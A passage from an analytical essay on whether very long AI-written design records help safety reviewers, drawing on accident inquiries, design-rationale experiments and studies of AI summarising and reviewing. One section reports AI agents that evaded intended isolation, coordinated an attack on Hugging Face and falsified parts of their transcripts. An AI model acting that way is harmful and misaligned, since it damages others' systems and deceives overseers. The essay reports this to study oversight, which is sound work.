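Haddon-Cave still wanted engineers to write safety cases, but shorter ones that focused on risk. He called them "invaluable" when people use them properly. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) uses the Nimrod as an argument for safety cases, because Haddon-Cave found that a competent one would have saved the aircraft. According to the same paper, practice across industries "remains mixed" 16 years after his review.

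### What accident reports leave out

The table compares the three cases.

| Case | Was the hazard in the documents? | Did the approvers know about it? | What part did volume play? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 501 | Partly. The partners had agreed on the assumption, but the specification omitted the trajectory and the limits of use. | Insiders knew about the decision but not the danger. Outside reviewers probably knew about neither. | It probably helped to hide the assumption from outsiders. |
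| Boeing 737 MAX | In scattered pieces. Boeing did not submit documents detailing the low-speed change. | Some FAA staff knew about the change, but key engineers did not. | Long, fragmented documents made review harder, but missing information, delegation and pressure also mattered. |
| Nimrod XV230 | Yes, as hazard H73, but without a proper assessment. | QinetiQ did not read the reports. The ministry's team read them carelessly and later misjudged the hazard. | It may have discouraged reading and lent false assurance. Errors and concealment did more harm. |

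Of the three cases, Ariane 501 best supports the concern that too much paperwork hides hazards, but even there, the amount of paperwork was not why insiders missed the danger. In the other two cases, a complete and honest record would have corrected some of what went wrong.

These cases can't show how often long files lead reviewers to miss hazards, because they come from inquiries, which governments and companies set up after accidents. Suppose long files describe 1,000 serious hazards and reviewers catch 990 of them. If the other ten cause accidents, ten inquiries will each describe a long file in which reviewers missed a hazard. Anyone who read only those inquiries would conclude that reviewers can't cope with long files, even though they caught 99% of the hazards.

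Lions wrote in the Ariane board's report that reviewers in a programme of that size deal successfully with "literally thousands" of problems and potential failures. Nobody writes a public report when a reviewer notices an unprotected conversion and an engineer protects it. Nearly every rocket and airliner also has a long file, so nearly every accident to one will involve a long file even if length does no harm.

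Hindsight also distorts judgments of how easy the hazard was to find. An investigator knows which pipe caught fire and can go straight to H73, but the people who approved the Nimrod had to pick it out from the other hazards. The case doesn't show how hard that would have been for a careful reader, because QinetiQ's representatives had not opened the reports.

Accident reports can also make review look better than it is, because a hazard that reviewers miss may do no harm for years. The unprotected conversion caused no failures on Ariane 4. The Nimrod flew with both the hot pipe and permanent refuelling equipment for about 17 years before the fire. Systems in use today may contain other missed hazards, which won't appear in accident reports unless they cause an accident.

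## When does a very detailed design record help?

A very detailed design record can help readers who already know what they want to find out. An engineer who wants to change a part can look up why it has its present form, and an investigator can reconstruct how an accident happened. Neither has to read the whole record, so if the search works, the other 3,499 entries for the pump barely slow them down. Most of the evidence so far concerns people who had to notice something without knowing what to look for, which is harder.

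Suppose the pump's pipeline had originally been 50 metres long, and the AI agent had recorded that the inlet valve could safely close in half a second because the pipe was so short. Ten years later, the owner wants to move the tank three kilometres away. An engineer searches for every decision that depends on the pipeline's length, finds the one about the valve, and makes the valve close more slowly. Ariane 501 was lost after a similar change, in which engineers reused software whose limits had suited an older rocket.

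In *When Code Outlives the People Who Wrote It*, the software researcher Rainer Koschke describes a hardware company that spent millions on rewriting the software for a machine that tests computer chips. The new team couldn't tell how much work it would take to match the old program because nobody had documented years of design decisions, and the company eventually went back to maintaining the old one. Koschke adds that an AI would have done no better, since nobody can put unrecorded decisions into a prompt. He doesn't name the company, and the story appears on a software vendor's website, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

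### A record designed for looking things up

*A Rational Design Process* (Parnas and Clements, 1986) argued that nobody designs software by deriving it step by step from a complete statement of what it must do. Customers don't know exactly what they want, and designers learn facts late that force them to go back. The paper advised designers to fake an orderly process by writing the documents it would have produced and correcting them after every change of mind. Mathematicians similarly publish a polished proof instead of the tortuous one they found first, because their readers care about the theorem, not how it was discovered.

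An AI agent that logs each decision as it makes it produces what Parnas and Clements called "stream of consciousness" documentation, in which a fact appears wherever the author happened to think of it. They considered poor organisation a more basic fault than missing or wrong information, because readers who can't find where a fact belongs can't tell that it is missing or correct it if it is wrong. They also said that long-winded, repetitive prose makes readers inattentive. An accurate and complete log could still be poorly organised and long-winded.

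"A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It" recommends listing the questions a document must answer, refining them until each defines one section, and only then writing the answers, with each fact in exactly one place. The result is a polished account of the design, with one exception. It also records every rejected alternative and the reasons for rejecting it, because later engineers will wonder about the same things. Defenders of exhaustive documentation agree about keeping that record.

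One section they required covers "undesired events", meaning what the system should do when something goes wrong and it can't do everything it should. They complained that most requirements documents ignored such situations and left the decision to the programmer. Entry 2,140 of the pump's record, on the failed level gauge, is such a decision. In a document organised their way, a reviewer would find it in a section about failures instead of somewhere among 3,500 entries.

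Parnas and Clements cited a 1978 requirements document for the software of the A-7E, a US Navy attack aircraft, as evidence that the method is worth the effort. Long after the software entered service, testers still used the document to choose tests, and engineers used it to work out what a change could affect. This is a single success story, and Parnas helped write the document.

Parnas and Clements acknowledged that a reference work is harder to browse than an introduction. This matters for safety because a reviewer might come across an unsuspected danger while browsing. The rule that each fact belongs in only one place also puts the valve's closing time in one section and the pipeline's length in another. Parnas and Clements wanted a table of which programs need which others to work correctly, but a similar table for the pump wouldn't connect the valve with the pipe, because the valve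 closes correctly however long the pipe is.

### Why engineers seldom recorded their reasons

From the 1980s onwards, researchers built tools for recording design rationale, the reasons behind a design. *Documenting Design Decision Rationale to Improve Individual and Team Design Decision Making* (Falessi, Cantone and Becker, 2006) describes Conklin and Begeman's gIBIS as a prominent example of an argument-based approach. Designers record each issue, the possible responses to it, and the arguments for and against each response.

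For the pump, one issue would be what the controller should do if the level gauge stops responding. It could keep using the last valid reading, stop the pump or switch to a second gauge. Keeping the last reading would prevent a brief fault from interrupting a delivery, but the tank might overflow. A designer who had to write down the arguments against each option might have noticed this risk before choosing.

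Few companies adopted such methods. Falessi, Cantone and Kruchten (2008), in *Value-Based Design Decision Rationale Documentation*, attribute much of this to a mismatch between who does the work and who benefits. Designers make their most important decisions when they are busiest, so they put off writing down their reasons. The benefit comes later, usually to someone else and often after the original designer has moved to another project. Some experts also prefer to keep what they know to themselves.

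Designers can't predict what later readers will need, so those who document their reasons tend to include everything that might be useful. According to Falessi and colleagues, the record then becomes too much work to write, maintain and read.

In the 2006 experiment, trained students took 17 minutes on average to document one decision and three minutes to update it. At 17 minutes each, documenting the pump's 3,500 decisions would take one person nearly 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work.

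An AI agent removes most of these obstacles. It can write down the reason for each decision as it makes it, however busy the project is, and revise the entry when the design changes. It doesn't need to benefit from the record itself. It still can't predict what later readers will need, but it can record everything, which leaves only the effort of reading. Falessi and colleagues also found that people don't know which reasons are worth reading for which purpose, and a longer record gives them more to sort through.

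### Experiments with recorded reasons

The 2006 experiment also tested whether recording the reasons for design decisions helps. Fifty master's students in Rome took over an imaginary hospital software project whose original designers had left and whose requirements had changed. Each student had to reconsider two design decisions. They received the full reasoning for one, including the alternatives and how well each served the project's goals, but only the outcome for the other. Teams of five then discussed their members' decisions and agreed on an answer to each.

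| | With reasons | Without reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions by individuals | 86% | 64% |
| Correct sets of five decisions by teams | 67% | 11% |
| Average time for individuals | 11 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Average time for teams | 17 minutes | 19 minutes |

The reasons made decisions significantly more accurate and had no significant effect on speed. The team figures come from only nine teams and amount to about six successes against one, so they are weaker evidence than they look.

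The definition of "correct" is a bigger weakness. Falessi and colleagues counted an answer as correct if most participants chose it, though they also judged it the most useful option in every case. People who read the same reasoning are likely to reach the same conclusion, even if it is wrong, so some of the improvement may have been agreement rather than accuracy. If the students had read the pump agent's plausible reason for closing the valve fast, most of them might have agreed with it.

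Falessi and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Bratthall, Johansson and Regnell (2000), in which 17 people from industry and universities judged how changes would affect two complex systems. People with a record of the reasons for the design were significantly faster and more accurate on one system, but the results for the other were inconclusive.

More recent experiments tested traceability links, which connect a decision or requirement to the parts of a system it affects. *Effects of Traceability Links in Evolving Architectures* compared engineers who had these links with a control group that didn't. The engineers with links were better at finding the parts a change would affect, and the paper calls the evidence strong. This supports the defenders' example of the lengthened pipeline, as long as the designer knew that the valve and the pipeline were connected and added the link.

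Even readers who have a question may not find the answer in the record. *Assessing the usability and efficiency of design rationale* (1997) summarises a study by Karsenty in which designers reused an earlier solution to a mechanical engineering problem and had documents explaining the reasons behind it. The documents answered 41% of the designers' questions. An exhaustive record should answer more, but it can't answer a question that the original designer never considered.

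All these experiments compared having certain information with not having it. None put the same information in records of different lengths, and none planted a hazard. *Evaluating Design Rationale in Architecture* notes that very few studies show whether recording more reasons improves quality, and its own experiment had only ten participants, all experienced architects. The results therefore support recording reasons, but they don't show that recording every reason is better than recording only the important ones.

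### What readers ask for and what they leave out

The 2008 experiment by Falessi and colleagues more directly addresses how much to write. Fifty students used records of design decisions for five tasks, such as checking a design, detecting conflicts with new requirements and judging the effect of a change. Each record could contain up to 13 types of information, and after each task the students rated every type as useless, optional or required.

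Their answers depended on the task, and for some types of information, such as a decision's status, they differed greatly between tasks. Falessi and colleagues estimated that a record containing only what most readers of a given kind needed would take about half the effort to write. Falessi, Cantone and Capilla repeated the experiment in Madrid and confirmed that usefulness depends on the reader's purpose (*Value-based design decision rationale documentation*, 2008). *The value of design rationale information* (Falessi, Briand and colleagues, 2013) reports two experiments, with 75 students in total, in which about half of the items were again enough.

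Defenders of exhaustive documentation have a good reply to these findings in the detailed ratings. On average across the five tasks, the students rated the description of the issue as required 91% of the time, the assumptions behind the decision 49% of the time, and related decisions 28% of the time. A record trimmed to what most readers want would therefore often leave out the assumptions and usually the related decisions. The engineers who reused Ariane 4's software needed the assumptions, and the reviewer who approved the pump's fast valve needed the related decisions.

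The students rated what felt useful for their task. Falessi and colleagues did not test whether the full record made the students' answers safer or more correct. A reader who doesn't know that two decisions interact has little reason to rate the other as required when studying one. Ratings like these are therefore a poor guide to which parts of a record matter for safety. Falessi and colleagues expected related decisions to become the most important type of information once tools let readers move quickly between them.

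### Reading 70,000 messages after an attack

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they had been communicating on a message board. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used a huge record to investigate the attack afterwards, and published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each a very long log of one agent's actions and reasoning.

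Working eight hours a day, three people would have had about seven seconds for each message or file and no time for the transcripts. The investigators therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. An AI classifier sorted the messages by subject so that they could plot the activity hour by hour. It distinguished two of the subjects so poorly that the investigators merged them. To estimate how widely a leading agent had handed out tasks, they sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received tasks that originated with it.

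With these methods, they established that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack, and they reconstructed the order of events day by day. They were more cautious about motives and couldn't explain why a large group of agents had stopped at the same time. The report gives preliminary answers to seven questions that defined the investigation's scope.

The investigators also misunderstood a word that appeared often in the messages. They thought it referred to a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it referred to an agent's name. They noted that a small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from their data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

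This case is an imperfect test of accurate documentation because the agents wrote the messages for one another, not for reviewers, and had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. It still supports keeping a detailed record, since three people could hardly have reconstructed the behaviour of 1,200 agents in six days without one.

Unlike a reviewer approving a new design, the investigators knew that an attack had happened and had a list of questions about it. The message board had been active for more than two days before the attack began. Anyone reading it then would have had to recognise which messages were dangerous without knowing what they would lead to.

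### Looking up and discovering

Detailed records clearly help readers look up the answer to a question they already have, and most of the evidence in their favour comes from that kind of use. The engineers in the experiments had a change to assess, the A-7E's testers had tests to choose and METR had an attack to explain. To discover a hazard, a reader often has to come up with the question as well, because a hidden hazardous feature may be one that nobody has thought to ask about.

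Reviewers can narrow this gap by asking questions that apply to almost any system. A reviewer can ask "What happens if this sensor fails?" without suspecting any particular sensor. Suppose the pump system has 40 parts and a reviewer asks five standard questions about each, such as what happens if the part stops, sticks, gives a wrong reading, or acts too early or too late. That makes 200 questions, one of which leads to entry 2,140. If each takes ten minutes to look up and think about, the reviewer needs about 33 hours, a little more than a quarter of the three weeks available.

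With a good index, reviewers would take about as long to look up answers to 200 standard questions in a record of 3,500 entries as in one of 350, because the time depends on the number of questions. The longer record would answer more of the questions, so the extra detail helps with hazards that standard questions cover.

In the earlier table's invented figures, the human record prevented 12% of accidents and the AI record, without triage, prevented 5.4%. Suppose that when a standard question covers a hazard, reviewers always find the relevant passage if it exists. For those hazards, the human record would prevent 20% of accidents (0.4 × 0.5) and the AI record would prevent 90% (1 × 0.9). If the figures for other hazards stay the same, the AI record does better overall once standard questions cover about 9% of all hazards. If reviewers recognise the danger in only half of all the AI's relevant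 passages, standard questions must cover about 23%.

This calculation somewhat overstates the benefit of the AI record. Reviewers who found no answer in the human team's documents could ask the engineers or test the pump, so they would catch more than 20% of the hazards that the questions cover. Time spent on the questions would also leave less time for reading everything else. But even after accounting for both, a list of questions could easily make a long record an advantage instead of a burden.

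An exhaustive record also makes a failed search more informative. If a search of an ordinary record finds nothing about pressure surges, the engineers may have considered them without writing anything down. In a truly exhaustive record, the same result means the designer probably never considered them, which is a strong warning. The search can still miss relevant entries if the reviewer and the record use different terms, since the record might call a surge "hydraulic shock". Parnas and Clements complained that software documents often used many terms for the same concept, and they kept dictionaries of defined terms to prevent this.

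Standard questions are less reliable in the valve example. A reviewer who asked what happens if the valve closes too fast would find the closing time and the pipe's length, but not the consequence, because the AI agent never worked it out. The question would at least make the reviewer think about fast closing, which the original reviewer didn't do.

A reviewer who asks about one failed part at a time may never consider dangerous combinations in which both parts work exactly as designed but don't suit each other. Asking the five questions about every pair of the 40 parts would mean 3,900 questions, or 650 hours at ten minutes each. A team reviewing a pump could do that, but a system with thousands of parts would have too many pairs to check.

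Lists of standard questions also reflect what people have learned, often from accidents. Since Three Mile Island, reviewers know to ask whether an indicator light shows a valve's position or only the command sent to it. A reviewer in 1978 could have found the answer in a complete record within minutes, but would have needed a reason to look for it. Engineers have a long list of questions about pumps, valves and gauges because they have seen such parts fail for generations. A new kind of system may have an equally complete record, but reviewers have had few failures to learn from.

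## Can AI read the record on the reviewers' behalf?

A language model could read the pump controller's 3,500 entries in far less than three weeks. If AI has made the record too long for people to read, perhaps AI can also make it manageable. This is the main reply to the worry about volume, and it covers three uses.

Reviewers could ask an AI for a summary, such as 20 pages on how the controller works and what might go wrong. They could have it judge every entry and flag the suspect ones, so that they spend their time on those rather than on details like the colour of a warning label. Or they could ask it questions in ordinary language and get answers that cite particular entries. Because a language model doesn't depend on matching words, a question about pressure surges could lead to an entry that uses the term "hydraulic shock".

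Zhang, Lu and Zhu (2025), in *DOCUEVAL*, describe a document-checking tool with two sensible precautions. Each finding comes with the passage that supports it, and reviewers must record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the tool on one research paper and did not measure how often its findings were right.

Links to the source help reviewers check what an AI shows them, but not what it leaves out. A reviewer can check a sentence in a summary against the linked entry, but if the summary omits entry 2,140, nothing on the page prompts anyone to look for it. The same problem arises when the AI fails to flag an entry or answers that the record contains nothing about surges. All three uses therefore depend on how often an AI misses something important.

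### Sorting 50,000 responses

In 2025, the Independent Water Commission asked the public how England and Wales should regulate their water companies, and received 50,114 responses. Officials sorted them by theme with Consult, the government's own AI tool. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results.

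The government also compared Consult with two groups of human experts. Consult agreed with at least one group almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favors Consult, because it could match either group when the two disagreed. The F1 score, where 1 means perfect agreement, is a fairer measure. Consult scored 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other, so on this task Consult agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other.

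However, the task was much easier than finding a hazard. The Independent Water Commission (2025) reports that 48,345 of the responses, or 96%, came through four campaigns, one of which gave its supporters a uniform template. The documents that most resembled a design record were the long submissions that water companies, regulators and environmental groups sent in their own formats, and the commission's policy experts analysed those individually.

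Small mistakes also matter less when the aim is to count themes. For one question, 361 people wrote in their own answer, and 19% mentioned nationalisation. If Consult had misfiled three of those answers, the figure would have changed by less than one percentage point. But misfiling one entry out of 3,500 could hide the failed level gauge. The experts spent 22 hours checking, which is less than two seconds per response, so they must have checked only a sample. That works well for verifying a percentage, but it is likely to miss a single dangerous item.

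### Errors that people had missed

AI has also found serious errors that people overlooked. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, describes a mistake in Estonian legislation that let online casinos avoid tax, costing the state about €2 million a month. A member of the public flagged it with an AI error-checker they had built largely by telling another AI what they wanted. The prime minister has since encouraged parliament to consider using such tools.

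This is close to what a reviewer of a design record needs. Everyone who worked on the law had access to its text, and an AI tool found a consequence they had missed. But we can't tell from one success how many other errors the tool missed or how many harmless clauses it flagged.

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) brings together several such figures for computer code. In one test, individual AI tools found between 20% and 32% of the problems, and four tools together found 41.5%. In another, the best tool found about three-quarters. The share of AI comments that are correct varies even more. About 75% of one industrial tool's comments were correct, but in another test, tools that found a large share of the problems were right in only about 5% of their comments. Some of the favourable numbers come from companies that sell the tools, and Yang and colleagues warn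 that such tests can be self-serving.

AI tools find real defects in code, sometimes most of them, but often with many false alarms. Their findings are easier to check in code than in a design record, because a tool or its developers can run the program and see whether it fails.

### What AI summaries keep and lose

Hospitals already have records that AI both writes and reads. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested what happens when AI-written notes accumulate in these records. They took the records of 300 hospital stays from before the era of language models and inserted AI summaries of the earlier notes. The summaries made up between 5% and 50% of the finished record. A second model read each record and wrote an account of the patient's stay, which the researchers compared with the one a clinician had written. In other versions of the same records,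 they inserted an equal amount of copied human text or standard boilerplate.

The copied text and the boilerplate made little difference, even when they filled half the record. The AI summaries did some harm. When they filled half the record, an AI judge rated the accuracy of the final accounts almost half a point lower, on a five-point scale, than with the same amount of copied text or boilerplate. That loss is modest, about half the ordinary variation between runs of the model. But the accounts moved further from the clinicians' versions with all seven reading models that Liu and colleagues tried. They also became longer and included more claims that the clinicians had left out.

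The harm therefore came from the content the AI chose to write. Length alone did not cause it, and the loss disappeared when the model merely rephrased the copied notes. Perhaps the reading model gives more weight to a detail once an earlier summary has repeated it. An exhaustive design record that restates each decision in an entry, a chapter overview and a general summary could have the same effect.

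The original records were short, at most about 24,000 words each. The record of 20,000 decisions from the earlier example would be about 400 times as long, and a model that handles the short records may not handle one of that length. Confidentiality rules also required the researchers to run every model on their own computers, so they used openly available models and none of the strongest commercial ones. Newer models might well lose less.

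A second experiment is more relevant to hazards. Liu and colleagues edited one passage in each record to mention a possible diagnosis that appeared nowhere else, the kind a doctor might list without believing it. They feared that models would repeat it, and the main reading model did so in 25% of its accounts when the diagnosis was related to the patient's illness and in 16% when it was not. Across six models, the rates ranged from about 3% to 31%.

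The same figures are worrying for design reviewers for the opposite reason, because a summary might leave out a true warning. The warning may be one cautious sentence in a long record, for example that fast closure *may* raise the pressure in a long pipe. If AI summaries treated it as they treated these diagnoses, they would leave it out more than two-thirds of the time. Reviewers could not detect the omission from the usual quality scores, which hardly differed between records with and without the diagnosis.

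AI may do better when summarizing design documentation. A good summary should omit a diagnosis with no support, and reviewers can ask specifically for every warning. The two models with the most accurate accounts also repeated the planted diagnosis most often, so stronger models may keep more of what they read. But an accurate, well-written summary can still omit a hazard. Eser and colleagues found a similar problem in AI-written drug summaries, which were mostly correct but underemphasized the critical findings.

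### What AI reviewers failed to raise

Yang and colleagues tested the second use, flagging, on "instruction files", which tell coding agents how to behave in a software project. Like a design record, and unlike code, these files are ordinary prose that no program can run to check whether it is correct.

The researchers collected changes to such files in popular open-source projects and identified 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised and that were confirmed on checking. They then gave the same changes, with the whole project for context, to three AI review tools: Codex with GPT-5.5, OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4-pro, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenCode found 3.9% of the human reviewers' concerns, Claude Code 3.2% and Codex 1.3%. Together, the three tools found 6.9%.

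About a third of the concerns humans raised were that something was missing, such as a command or prerequisite the agent would need. The best tool raised 27 of those 648 concerns, about 4%. The tools also did poorly on whether a rule should exist at all. They did a little better on concerns about claims they could check against the project, such as a broken command or an outdated statement, but found only about one in 15 of these.

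In the projects' own history, the AI reviewers' comments were mostly superficial. Formatting and similar matters accounted for 19% of them, compared with 3% of human comments. Another 40% were walkthroughs, which described the change file by file without judging it. A busy approver could easily mistake a walkthrough for a review.

These very poor results probably understate what AI review can do. Yang and colleagues gave the tools no credit for valid concerns that the human reviewers had not raised. They ran each tool once, using its standard review command, which was presumably designed for code. About a third of Codex's reviews were single-sentence dismissals under 600 characters long, so a more insistent request might have produced fuller reviews. They also tested Claude Sonnet, which is not Anthropic's largest model.

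The study also had no human comparison, so we can't tell from the 3.9% figure how much worse the AI tools were than people. Many of the concerns depended on an insider's knowledge or preferences, so a second human reviewer might also have raised only a small share of them. The experts who sorted the water responses agreed with each other barely half the time on a much simpler task.

The low figures still matter, because the people who wrote the changes acted on 71% of the concerns that all three tools missed, compared with 55% of those that at least one tool caught. This is partly a result of the method, since the researchers used those people's responses as one sign of whether a concern was valid. But these percentages don't support the idea that AI tools miss only trivial problems.

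For the pump, the AI tools' most worrying weakness is that they seldom raised concerns about missing content, while people often did. The pump's record contains no calculation of the pressure surge, and a reviewer would have to notice that it is missing.

### Do people do better with AI's help?

A company would probably give the AI to its reviewers rather than let it review the record alone, and expect the combination to do better than either. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) tested this on published social science research in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that either worked without AI, used AI as an assistant, or let an AI do the work with minimal guidance. Each team tried to reproduce a study's results from its data and code, looked for errors and tested whether the conclusions held up under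 other reasonable methods.

The assisted teams reproduced results about as often as the human-only teams, and both did far better than the AI-led teams. But AI assistance seems to have made people worse at finding major errors, the task closest to finding hazards. *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, the 2025 version of the paper by Brodeur and colleagues, reports that the human-only teams found significantly more major errors than either other group. The assisted teams found 0.4 more major errors per team than the AI-led teams.

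Perhaps people searched less hard once an AI had already looked, or perhaps they spent their time instructing and correcting it. If they searched less hard, Zhang and colleagues' rule that reviewers judge first and see the AI's findings afterwards might help. If instructing and correcting the AI took up their time, they would need a better tool.

The first version appeared in 2025, so the AI systems involved were at least a generation older than those available now. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that newer agents can reproduce findings, which would improve the AI-led teams' weakest result. It wouldn't settle whether they can detect major errors. A rerun succeeds if the numbers match, but there is no equally clear test for noticing that the analysis was the wrong one.

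Brodeur and colleagues think even the old AI-led approach, which reproduced 37% of the results, could be useful where cost or scale rules out human review. Most entries in an exhaustive record are in that position. If reviewers have time for only 6% of them, the other 94% will go unread unless an AI reads them.

### One real flag in a hundred

Suppose 10 of the 20,000 decisions in the earlier example are hazardous, and an AI filter is much better than the tools in Yang and colleagues' study. It flags 90% of the hazardous decisions and only 5% of the harmless ones. It will produce 9 true flags and about 1,000 false ones (5% of 19,990). Reviewers would have about one-twentieth as many decisions to read, but fewer than one in 100 of those would be hazardous.

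The false flags outnumber the true ones because there are 19,990 harmless decisions, and even a low error rate across that many produces a lot of false flags. Someone who hears that the filter is "95% accurate" on harmless entries may assume that a flag is probably right, when it is almost certainly wrong.

The filter is still very useful. At the earlier rate, judging all 20,000 entries would take about 3,500 hours, while judging only the flagged ones would take about 175. In three weeks, one reviewer could judge about two-thirds of the flagged entries and see about six of the ten hazards. Without the filter, the same reviewer would get through 3% of the record and probably see none. But people tend to miss what they rarely find, so a reviewer who has dismissed 100 flags in a row may dismiss the next one too quickly.

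The filter missed the tenth hazard, which is among the nearly 19,000 entries it did not flag. Sampling those entries wouldn't help much, because a reviewer who picked 300 at random would have less than a 2% chance of including it. Finding no hazards in the sample would also be weak evidence that the filter had missed few, since at 95% confidence that result is compatible with as many as 190 hazards among the unflagged entries.

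An obvious improvement is to pass the flagged entries through a second filter. The table shows what happens if the second filter has the same error rates as the first.

| Method | Entries left to review | Hazards among them | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20,000 | 10 | 1 in 2,000 |
| One filter | about 1,009 | 9 | 1 in 112 |
| Second filter, independent errors | about 58 | about 8 | 1 in 7 |
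| Second filter, identical errors | about 1,009 | 9 | 1 in 112 |

If the filters make their mistakes independently, the reviewers are left with 58 entries, which they could study in a week or two. But if the second filter makes the same mistakes as the first, it removes nothing.

A filter that judges one entry at a time would also miss the fast valve. But AI readers could try to check all 200 million pairs of entries, which no team of people could. At 500 words per entry, all the pairs come to roughly 270 billion tokens. That is about twice what OpenAI's agents produced for the Navier–Stokes proof, so it would be expensive but possible. The obstacle would be false flags, because at a rate of 5% the filter would wrongly flag 10 million pairs. To leave the reviewers with only 200 false flags, it could wrongly flag only one harmless pair in a million.

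### When the writer and the checker make the same mistake

How much a second filter adds depends on whether AI systems make independent mistakes, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a plan to have AI agents do much of the research into whether future AI systems will behave as intended. They ask what could go wrong even without deliberate sabotage or deception, much as the doubt about exhaustive documentation assumes good faith.

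One of their concerns is that agents may share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training data and training methods, so they are more likely than different people to make the same mistakes. Suppose the model that designed the pump failed to account for pressure surges. If another copy checks entry 310, it will probably accept the stated reason, as the first copy did. A model from a different company might do better, but it will have learned from much of the same text.

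The results from Yang and colleagues give some idea of how much the tools' findings overlap. If the three tools had succeeded and failed independently, together they should have raised about 158 of the 1,912 concerns, and all three should almost never have raised the same one. They raised 132, including three that all the tools raised. Some of this overlap arose because certain concerns were easier to spot. That is also why adding checkers helps less than expected, since each one finds the easy problems again.

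Using the same model to write and read the records isn't always harmful. When Liu and colleagues had a model read hospital records containing its own summaries, its accounts deteriorated about as much as the main reading model's did. However, the experiment measured general quality, not whether the reader could catch the writer's errors.

Training and revision can also concentrate errors where checkers don't look. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers train models partly on human approval, which removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves those they don't. Something similar could happen if an honest designer revises each entry until an AI checker flags nothing more, since the remaining problems will be the ones the checker can't detect. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 230 publications and records about AI in scientific publishing in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms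 Race*. They conclude that tests of AI reviewers can overstate the reviewers' reliability once authors can query them and adapt.

Even if every finding is sound, someone must combine them into a judgement about the whole system. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each present evidence that an AI system is safe. The combined evidence looks overwhelming, but if all ten papers rely on the same unproven theory, an error in that theory could undermine them all.

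Suppose ten AI reports on the pump each conclude, by a different route, that the pipe can withstand the controller's commands, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be one in ten billion. But if all ten take the maximum pressure from the same table, and there is a 10% chance that its author forgot about surges, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%. A reviewer who relied on the first figure would underestimate the risk by a factor of at least a billion, even if every calculation in the reports was correct.

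A longer record makes this harder, because there are more findings and more ways for them to depend on one another. A dependency between two reports that use the same method is easy to find, but others involve whole groups of findings and don't show up in any pair. Reviewers could ask an agent to select the few findings that matter most, but they would then have to trust its selection, as Bowkis and colleagues note.

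This part of the paper is an argument, not an experiment. AI safety research is an unusually hard case because researchers often can't test their conclusions safely, but a pump company can fill a pipe with water, shut the valve and measure the pressure. One such test would be worth more than the ten reports because it doesn't depend on the table.

### Compressing the record into something people can check

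Bowkis and colleagues also propose a way to reduce the volume, which they call "compactification". An agent would periodically replace a large body of research with a few new pieces of work, written to capture as much as possible of what the original research established. To score the result, a separate agent would read only the new work and try to predict the original conclusions. Developers could train agents to improve this score, and people would check the short version.

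For the pump, one agent would compress the 3,500 entries into perhaps 20 pages. A second agent would use those pages to answer questions about the full record, such as what the controller does when the level gauge fails. Its answers would test what the pages leave out, and an ordinary summary has no comparable test. The method also meets Simon's condition for saving attention, because it takes in far more information than it puts out.

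A competent predictor can guess most routine decisions without help, so the short version only needs to include the surprising ones. For example, most engineers would expect a pump to stop when its level gauge fails. A predictor that guessed this would be wrong, so the author of the short version would gain by stating what the controller does. This is useful because unusual choices are a reasonable place to look for hazards, although the author would earn the same reward for reporting an unusual colour for a warning label.

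However, the score counts all conclusions equally unless someone weights them. If seven of 3,500 entries describe hazards, a short version that led to correct predictions about every entry except those seven would score 99.8%. Giving the dangerous entries more weight would solve this, but only for dangers somebody had already identified. The pressure surge is harder to catch because the full record contains no statement about it. An agent could predict every entry correctly without anyone learning that the pipe might split. Bowkis and colleagues list compactification as an idea for future research and report no test of it.

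### What a machine-checked proof leaves for people to read

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish "fuzzy" tasks, where experts may disagree about whether an answer is good, from "crisp" tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, where experts can verify success. This suggests that reviewers could also avoid reading the record by having the AI prove that the design is safe and letting a computer check the proof.

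Programs called proof assistants can do the checking. The author writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, where each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small part of the program, the kernel, verifies every step. If the kernel accepts the proof, nobody needs to read it, even if an AI wrote it and it runs to a million lines. The kernel is an ordinary program with no training data, so it doesn't share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the proof.

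A proof can also cover combinations of decisions. If an AI proved that the pressure in the pipe never exceeds what the pipe can withstand, the result would cover the valve, the pipe's length and every other decision in the mathematical model together, so nobody would have to check 200 million pairs.

But the kernel only establishes that the proof supports the statement, so people still have to check that the statement is the one they need. Suppose the AI proves that the pump never runs when the level reading is above 95%. A reviewer might take this to mean that the tank can't overflow. But if the gauge sticks at 50%, the pump can overfill the tank while the theorem remains true. The reviewer needed a statement about the petrol in the tank, with assumptions that allow for a broken gauge.

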